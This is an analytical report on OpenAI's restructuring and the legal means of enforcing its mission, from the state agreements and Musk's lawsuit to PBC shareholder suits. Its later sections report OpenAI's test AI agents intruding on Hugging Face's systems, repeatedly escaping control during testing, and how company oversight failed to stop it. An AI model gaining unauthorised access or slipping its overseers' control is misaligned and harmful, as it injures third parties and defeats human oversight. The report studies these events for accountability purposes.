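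The notice terms do not make clear whether it would count as a change of mission if the Foundation agreed to narrow the mission-only rule but left the mission itself unchanged. The Foundation could also weaken the Safety and Security Committee after giving "advance notice", for which the agreement sets no minimum period.

### Delaware's terms

Jennings hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction. Her office focused on whether safety would take priority and whether the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. She issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October, subject to commitments that match California's on appointments, the mission-only rule, the committee's veto and its separate chair. The coalition's cross-references suggest that Delaware also obtained the meetings, the annual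 reports and the 21-day notice.

Both states secured the Foundation's access to the PBC's research, models and employees. Under California's version, the PBC must provide reasonable help free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. This could matter as much to the Safety and Security Committee as to the Foundation's charitable work, because testing a model requires people who know how to do it.

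The announcement of Delaware's decision does not give Moelis's valuation or explain how Jennings concluded that the exchange was fair, so the public has to trust her judgment on what was probably the largest financial question in the review.

Some terms of California's agreement also reflect the state's own interests. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' duties, and the opening pages describe at length the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. Bonta listed the promise to stay among his main achievements. His emphasis is understandable because he answers to Californians, but the promise does nothing for most of the people the charity is meant to benefit. A state that wants to keep a large employer may also be reluctant to sue it.

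### What the states did not obtain

By its own terms, the agreement is complete, so anything it omits is not part of the deal. No public official or public vote chooses any director of the Foundation or the PBC. Not For Private Gain had called for independent directors with the expertise, staff and information to resist management, and for a body to oversee the changes, but it had not asked for a public seat either.

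The attorney general also has only a right to notice, not a right of consent, so OpenAI does not have to persuade the state before making a major change. The state has three weeks to study the proposal and would then have to persuade a judge to block it. An attorney general who has limited staff or is friendly to the company could let the time run out.

The coalition considered dual loyalty one of the main weaknesses in the Foundation's control, but the boards are not fully separate. The agreement also does not provide for a public hearing on any future change. The two offices negotiated the restructuring directly with OpenAI. People who wanted to influence the terms could write letters, but they could not see the terms until it was too late to change them.

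The nonprofit also lost its special authority over AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and the nonprofit's board could once cut off Microsoft's access to later technology by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft also keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. The Foundation can still veto unsafe releases, but it no longer has a separate right to withhold AGI from commercial use for humanity's benefit.

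### First reactions

Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was "thrilled" with the result, according to his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The reviews lasted more than a year, so "hastily" is unfair.

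Not For Private Gain found the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but much better than the December 2024 plan. It gave most credit to the mission-only rule, the committee's veto and the Foundation's power over appointments. It was disappointed by the loss of authority over AGI, and it could not judge the financial terms because OpenAI had disclosed neither the old caps nor the details of the warrant. This assessment deserves some weight because the coalition had opposed the restructuring and had little reason to praise the result.

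The coalition expected the structure's value to depend on how OpenAI used it. It suggested watching whether the Foundation appointed a qualified chief executive other than Altman and added an independent director with relevant expertise, and whether the committee got a proper staff. Not For Private Gain (2026) addressed compliance again the following September.

Public Citizen was more hostile. During the review, its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two officials to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that when the restructuring went through, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. He expected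 the Foundation to behave like a corporate foundation that serves the company's interests.

OpenAI answered that "the nonprofit remains in control of the for-profit", as Taylor put it when he announced the restructuring. Its lawyers had made the same argument in May, stressing that a majority-independent board controlled the business and that Microsoft had no seat on it.

Weissman overstated the point slightly, because the nonprofit's directors did try to impose their judgment when they dismissed Altman, although they failed. Taylor's answer was about legal rights, and it was correct. The Foundation can replace the PBC's board and stop a release, and the attorneys general can sue if its directors neglect their duties. Weissman doubted that the directors would ever use those rights against a company that nearly all of them also helped to run, and Taylor gave no example of them doing so.

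## Whether donors, shareholders or the public can sue to enforce a mission

If the Foundation's directors never used their powers over OpenAI, somebody else would have to take them to court. A judge will hear a case only from a person with standing, which normally means someone who has personally suffered a loss. Disapproving of a breach of someone else's contract, for example, isn't enough. This rule works badly for charities, because a charity can stray from its purpose without any one person losing much.

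### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Attorneys general normally enforce charities' purposes, and in California nobody else could until the state's Supreme Court decided *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* in 1964. The court allowed trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust to sue, partly because it saw practical problems in relying on one public official. It still wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public, but trustees posed less of a risk because they are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts this history because Musk's right to sue OpenAI depended on it.

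A director of a California nonprofit can also ask a court to remove a fellow director, as can the attorney general or a large enough group of members. OpenAI (2026) argued in a court filing that nobody else can, including former directors and donors.

Donors long had no standing to sue because a gift belongs to the charity once they have made it. The 1959 version of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, expressly excluded them. The 2012 version expressly includes the "settlor", the person whose gift created the trust. California's courts had already moved in this direction. In 2005 an appeals court allowed a suit to go ahead from a donor who had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. The donor complained that the university had taken the money without appointing a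 qualified person.

This exception covers only some gifts. A donor who gives money for a charity's general purposes makes an outright gift and keeps no right to enforce anything, but money given for a specific purpose can create a charitable trust. The difference is small, since a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" counts as specific even if the hospital mainly does research.

Members of the public do not have special-interest standing to enforce OpenAI's mission. A special interest must set a person apart from the rest of the public, and the mission is to benefit everyone, so no one can claim a larger share of it than anyone else. A narrower mission, such as serving the patients of a single clinic, might be easier for an individual to enforce because a judge could identify the beneficiaries.

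People injured by an AI product can still sue over their injuries. OpenAI was defending dozens of lawsuits in 2026, including one for wrongful death, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Those cases rest on duties that any company would owe, so a plaintiff who wins may get compensation but gains no right to make OpenAI follow its mission.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

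Musk was unusually well placed to test these rules because he had co-founded OpenAI, co-chaired it until he left the board in February 2018, and given it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in federal court in August 2024, originally with 26 claims. He mainly claimed that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that Altman and Brockman had breached the resulting charitable trust.

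Musk's standing to sue affected the case from the start. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she indicated that she would have been inclined to stop it if Musk's gifts had clearly created a trust, Fortune (2025) reported. If they had not created one, he had no right to challenge the restructuring. She thought whether they had was too close to call, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In May she dismissed three "derivative" claims, which Musk had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he lacked standing to sue for it, so he could continue only as a donor.

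OpenAI (2025) then asked her to end the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that no charitable trust existed. Much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor takes an immediate tax deduction, gives up ownership of the money and later recommends which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that he had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it.

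Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in January 2026 because Musk had kept the right to advise the funds, they had followed his advice, and a contrary ruling would have made many charitable gifts much harder to enforce. She found that he had standing both as the settlor and through his special interest. The parties disputed whether he had attached conditions to his gifts, and she left that question for trial.

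She also rejected OpenAI's argument that California's statute on such lawsuits did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and mostly operated there. The petitioners who wrote to Bonta in April 2025 had made a similar point about the state's authority. Her ruling does not bind other judges, but a future California attorney general could cite it.

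The evidence on the conditions was mixed. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". He also wrote that if they became a for-profit company within three months, their commitment would have been "a lie". But Musk had suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit business in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement the following March, but Musk replied to neither. When the press covered the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company.

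#### What Musk asked for

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers named only one remedy, which was for the nonprofit to pay Musk himself more than $100 billion. The lawsuit was meant to protect the charity, but this payment would have transferred a large part of its wealth to Musk. His expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan attributed to Musk's contributions.

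On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands and asked for all the wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to go to the nonprofit. He asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the October 2025 restructuring. He also wanted an order holding OpenAI to its original commitments, with the court keeping authority over future product releases and fundraising.

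Reports differ on the sum Musk claimed. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) says Wazzan traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion, and Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* puts it at more than $180 billion.

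OpenAI objected that recovering money for the nonprofit was the kind of derivative claim the judge had already dismissed. It added that a court supervising its products indefinitely would displace the two attorneys general. Any donor in Musk's position who seeks the money for himself would be taking it from the charity, but he may lack standing to seek it on the charity's behalf. The trial ended before the judge had settled on any remedy.

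#### The verdict

The trial began with jury selection on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors advised Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who made the final decision. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason.

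The time limit for the trust claim was three years, so the case depended on what Musk knew, or should have known, before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit business openly in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023.

Neither the jury nor the judge decided the merits, so it is still unresolved whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and, if they did, whether OpenAI broke it. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive", which is fair because the jurors had to weigh evidence to decide when Musk should have known. Savitt also said they had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", but they stopped at the first question on the verdict form and made no finding about most of what Musk alleged.

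The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No appeal ruling has changed the verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings about who knew what and when. According to the University of Western Australia article, any appeal is expected to stay with that narrow question. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove the breach.

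The article also takes the case as evidence that private individuals are poor enforcers of a nonprofit's obligations. The time limit for suing supports this view, because a company can leave its mission gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have been a capped-profit business under a nonprofit's full control, which would have been hard to portray as theft. When he sued later, with more to complain about, the jury found that he had waited too long. He had also founded a competitor, xAI, which gave him a reason to pursue an expensive case that few other donors could have afforded, and made it easy for OpenAI to attribute the suit to competition.

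Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 2023 crisis and profit caps comes from the lawsuit, in which Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever, Murati, Nadella and Altman under oath. The attorneys general had reviewed OpenAI for more than a year but published little of the evidence. The verdict concerns only Musk's delay in suing and does not decide whether an attorney general could still bring a similar claim.

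### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic has no parent charity, so neither the attorney general's charity powers nor a donor's rights apply to its business. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over its public benefit.

Under the Delaware Code, plaintiffs must together hold at least 2 percent of a PBC's outstanding shares to challenge how its directors balanced profit, the interests of affected people and the public benefit. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a private company worth $965 billion, 2 percent is $19.3 billion, an amount that only the founders and largest investors are likely to own. If the same company listed, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

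At Anthropic's offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough to sue. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could a group of small shareholders who pooled their holdings. OpenAI has not yet listed, and at its November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a plaintiff would need shares worth $25 billion.

Anthropic's Trust probably could not sue, because its single share is far less than 2 percent of the company and has no market price. Trustees who thought the directors were neglecting the public benefit would have to replace them instead. OpenAI's Foundation owns enough to sue, but it would find it simpler to replace the directors.

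Delaware has closed a possible loophole in the ownership threshold for suing. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) said that shareholders above the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", so a smaller shareholder could argue that they could still sue directly, over their own rights. The current text also applies the threshold to "any other type of action".

#### What a shareholder would have to prove

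A plaintiff who meets the threshold can sue, but the balancing duty is so loose that almost any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest satisfies it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director whose shares would gain from a product's early release can still vote for it. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must generally also have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so campaigners usually cannot buy shares afterwards to challenge it.

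Money damages are unlikely too. Delaware lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, directors without a conflict do not act disloyally or in bad faith merely by failing to balance the three interests, unless the charter provides otherwise. In most cases, therefore, the most a successful plaintiff could win is a court order changing the company's decision.

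Most shareholders would have little reason to pay for a lawsuit that might lower the share price. The most likely plaintiff is a campaign group or charity that holds shares in order to sue, and the $2 million threshold makes that feasible for the first time. But the lower threshold also helps investors who want to bring the same kind of claim to argue that the directors gave too much weight to the mission and too little to profit.

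The law's leniency protects directors whether they put safety or profit first. For a board that favors safety, this may be the most useful feature of the corporate form, because the board can delay a product and expect to win if investors sue.

#### Whether any court has enforced the duty

No court appears to have found that a Delaware PBC's directors neglected their public benefit. The Court of Chancery's July 2026 decision, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, came closest to testing the duty. The case involved MPower Financing, which lends to international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower ran short of cash in early 2025 and gave up control to two of its largest lenders.

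The plaintiffs accepted that the committee of directors who handled the deal was independent, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). They challenged the committee's search for a better offer but did not dispute how it weighed interests other than the shareholders', as Meredith Ervine notes on a blog for deal lawyers. The court therefore never had to decide what counts as neglecting a public benefit.

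The judge raised the possibility of "PBC enhanced scrutiny", a closer review of directors who sell control of a PBC, but dismissed the case without defining that standard because the directors were protected either way. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* describes that protection as a "statutory business judgment rule". The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that now trade publicly or plan to, so shareholders will have more chances to sue over the mission itself, though with almost no precedent in their favor.

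### Dropping the form

A company can also avoid the duty by ceasing to be a benefit corporation, as Musk's own AI company, xAI, did. He founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the declared aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's disclosure rules were stricter than Delaware's. xAI had to have an outsider assess its performance every year and publish a report, according to The Decoder.

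In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI in a California state court for abandoning its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only when CNBC reported it the following year. The strict reporting rules applied only while the company chose to keep the form, so they had offered little protection.

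OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to give up PBC status. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval. At Anthropic, the Trust can elect most of the board, which would have to propose the change. The founders could then supply the shareholder votes by themselves, unless the charter requires more than a majority. In both companies the protection comes from the people who hold the special shares, so PBC status would add little if they agreed to give it up.

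The possible enforcers differ as much in their motives as in their rights:

| Possible enforcer | What they can do in court | Incentive to act |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Enforce a charity's purpose and seek removal of its directors; no comparable power over a PBC without a charity in control | Answers to voters, but has limited staff and may want to keep a large employer |
| Director of the nonprofit | Sue over a breach of the charity's purpose and seek a fellow director's removal | Well informed, but would be suing colleagues, perhaps over a decision they made together |
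| Donor | Enforce conditions attached to a gift, if the donor can prove them and sues in time | Gains nothing if the money returns to the charity; may have other motives, such as rivalry |
| PBC shareholders above the threshold | Challenge how directors balanced profit and the public benefit | Usually lose money if the company puts safety first |
| PBC shareholders below the threshold | Nothing alone, but they can combine their holdings | Too little at stake to justify the cost, unless a campaign group organises them |
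| Enforcers of Anthropic's Trust (the company and some shareholders) | Sue trustees who neglect their duties | The trustees elect most of the company's board; shareholders mainly want profit |
| Members of the public | Sue over their own injuries, but not over the mission | The most to lose from an unsafe product, usually with the least information |

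## OpenAI's first year under the 2025 agreement

Attorneys general have the strongest legal means of enforcing a charity's mission, and two of them also had OpenAI's written promises to enforce. Bonta said in October 2025 that he would keep "a close eye" on whether OpenAI stuck to its mission, according to the California Department of Justice. The hardest test of those promises came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

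On 3 September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on the 20 concessions that it counted in the two states' terms.

| Coalition's rating | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compliant | Headquarters in California; the Foundation's control through Class N shares; the same mission for both organisations; publication of the Charter; the committee's power to require safety measures |
| Presumed compliant | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets held in California; the Foundation's approval of major changes; the committee's place under the Foundation; its chair's separation and access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; annual training |
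| Partially compliant | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | The mission-only rule on safety; staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors at the PBC |
| Uncertain | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | A second director who serves only the Foundation; the annual report on the mission |

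The coalition presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight terms because nothing public suggested a breach. Most of these terms concern contracts, meetings and votes that OpenAI does not have to disclose, so a breach could stay hidden for a long time.

Around the agreement's first anniversary, other critics published a harsher assessment, the *OpenAI Report Card*. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and had dismantled its safety teams. Some of these charges are better supported than others.

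### Board overlap and a new director

OpenAI had a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but gave each a seat on the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. It met the requirement on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. He joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation confirmed that he is only a non-voting observer at the PBC.

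Christiano joined nearly seven weeks before the deadline, so this was not really the last-minute step the report card describes. The report card also says the step was taken partly for publicity after the Hugging Face incident, which may well have influenced the timing. It is right that the change was small, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards, as the agreement allows.

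The choice of Christiano went further than the agreement required. In 2025 Not For Private Gain had suggested watching for an independent director with relevant expertise, which Christiano clearly has. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. He will keep that job but stay out of all its model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI, so the government will lose some of his expertise to a private board.

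Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is hard to apply to his own committee because OpenAI has disclosed so little about the committee's work.

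He may also be outvoted. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members in November 2025. If nobody has left since, three of its five members also sit on the PBC's board.

### Directors' business ties

The report card accuses OpenAI's leaders of "a pattern of self-dealing", relying largely on documents from Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Altman also owned about $1.7 billion of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. The report card values his total stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.

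Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors then in office had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They included Vélez and Vince, whose banks are OpenAI customers.

These are conflicts of interest, but self-dealing is a more serious charge. To establish it, outsiders would need to know who negotiated each contract, whether directors with a stake voted on it, and whether OpenAI paid a fair price. OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that it had adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy but has not published the details. A US House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

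OpenAI probably still has the independent majority the agreement requires, because Altman is the only director who works for the company and the PBC's board judges the other directors' outside interests. But those interests could affect the decisions the agreement was meant to protect. For example, a director whose business depends on OpenAI's models could lose money if the Foundation delayed a release.

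The Foundation's interests can also conflict with the PBC's. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their own partnerships from company funds. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the Foundation was paying for something the PBC would otherwise have bought. A single partnership is weak evidence, but it fits Weissman's prediction that the Foundation would behave like a corporate foundation.

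### The word "safely" and the safety teams

The report card also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's tax filings year by year and found that OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the mission statement in them. But a tax filing only summarises a nonprofit's purpose. The mission of both organisations is now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, as in the 2018 Charter. Not For Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI compliant with its promise to leave the mission unchanged.

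Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. The mission-only rule and the committee partly address his concern by making safety an explicit part of the directors' responsibilities. But the rule requires directors to judge safety questions by the mission alone, and the mission does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A director could sincerely believe that a quick release benefits humanity. OpenAI states online that the mission "requires simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact".

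The report card is less reliable on the safety teams. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four of them since the restructuring, but its own details spread the closures over roughly two years. OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The summary also wrongly places the closure of the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, "right before" the Hugging Face incident. That closure came to light in mid-August 2026, weeks after the incident, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

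Correcting the date does not help OpenAI much, because closing the Preparedness team just after a serious failure is arguably harder to justify. OpenAI reassigned the team's work to other groups, and the agreement does not require it to keep any particular team. But the committee's part-time members depend on company staff to find out which models are dangerous, and Preparedness had specialised in that question.

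### What the committee did before the incident

Kolter gave the fullest public account of the committee's work when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. On many other occasions the committee had held up a release by asking for more data. He also said that nobody at the company had resisted.

This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's mission lock has affected its products. It also weakens the claim that the directors never use their powers. But Kolter's testimony gave the public no details of when or why the committee acted. Some of the delays may predate the agreement, because the committee has had its authority since September 2024. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays that caused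 them little trouble.

The committee's remit is also unclear. Kolter told the Associated Press in late 2025 that it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that harm people's mental health. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right, and Not For Private Gain could not tell whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

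Staffing is a greater concern. The PBC had promised to help, but in September 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. When Taylor reported on the Foundation's progress in March, its new employees worked mainly on grantmaking. They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, who leads its grants for making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September.

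Taylor's testimony in Musk's lawsuit suggests that this division of labour was deliberate. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the Foundation has no duty to conduct. Even so, Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave responsibility for safety to the company that the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

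### Hugging Face as a test of governance

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June its responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After another problem on 4 July, OpenAI made a repair and resumed testing three days later. It took about a week to realise that its own models had intruded on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

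Not For Private Gain suggested that these decisions might have breached the mission-only rule, but a breach would be difficult to prove. The rule governs how the PBC's directors make decisions, and it was apparently employees who ran the tests and responded to the warnings. If nobody brought the matter to the directors, they may never have made a decision the rule could cover. A duty on directors does little about dangerous choices made several levels below them unless it leads them to require staff to report those choices.

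The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented this harm either, because it happened during testing. But the committee also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could have demanded changes to the tests if it had known about the problem. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told it.

On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson promised a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). A month later OpenAI published its 37-page technical report alongside a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), which excluded the decision of 27 June and the earlier weeks, when the committee would have had the most time to intervene.

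For two weeks, OpenAI also paused training intended to prepare models for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August. In early September it released its new model, Astra, which it had classified as having critical capabilities in cyberattacks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, was supposed to be ready before any model reached that level. The company had last updated it in April 2025, so it did not specify safeguards for models like Astra. It also did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI promised in August to update it, but Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance.

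The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, so it presumably approved this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked about his view of its safety practices. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee asked for those assessments, set conditions on the release or had any part in the earlier pauses.

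OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. One of them had been its contact with METR and Redwood during the review, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The agreement has no term protecting employees who talk to outside evaluators, although the committee depends on insiders being willing to give it information.

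### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on California's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

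Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI may have concealed most of them, or it may have used a narrower definition in public. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

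No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged part of the background, including the missed warnings, and by 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations of misconduct by its models. Bonta still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public, which is different from missing warnings.

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, remove the nuisance, return any improperly obtained money, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled. The order to change its practices is probably the most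 important remedy, because a judge could then set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

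Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case the most serious. But this does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. The independent report is also weaker evidence of openness than it sounds, because OpenAI asked for it to cover only a limited period.

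### Why the agreement was not the basis for the suit

Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law rather than the 2025 agreement or charity law, though he filed in the court that the agreement names for disputes. He had good reasons to choose ordinary public law. To show a breach of the agreement's mission-only rule, he would need evidence of what the PBC's directors had considered, and perhaps evidence that they had considered the matter at all. Under the statute, he can compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct, regardless of who made the decisions. The statute also sets penalties, which the agreement does not.

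The same laws apply to companies that have no mission lock, so states did not need a charity in control of OpenAI to sue or investigate it. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to children and other users, and in June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general began investigating its treatment of users, as reported by Stan (2026) in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

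OpenAI's promises may still matter in court, because Bonta alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and then broke its own internal policies. A company that publishes a voluntary safety policy and ignores it may be guilty of misleading people, so consumer protection law can give such a policy some legal force. This encourages companies to follow their policies, but also to word them more vaguely.

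#### The Foundation as a defendant

Unusually, California is suing the Foundation, which is meant to guard the mission, along with the PBC. The complaint's introduction refers to both as "OpenAI" and does not separate what each of them did. Bonta may simply want any court order to bind the Foundation because it controls the PBC. But the lawsuit also makes it riskier for the Foundation to leave that control unused, because a court could find that the Foundation shares responsibility for what the PBC did.

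This may encourage the Foundation's directors to supervise the company more actively. It could also make them less independent, because the Foundation and the PBC now share an interest in defending themselves. The committee was overseeing the review of the incident, and any serious fault it found could become evidence against its own organisation.

Bonta is in an awkward position too, because he is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets but is asking a court to make the Foundation pay penalties. An order that covered only safety practices, or took money only from the PBC, would avoid this conflict.

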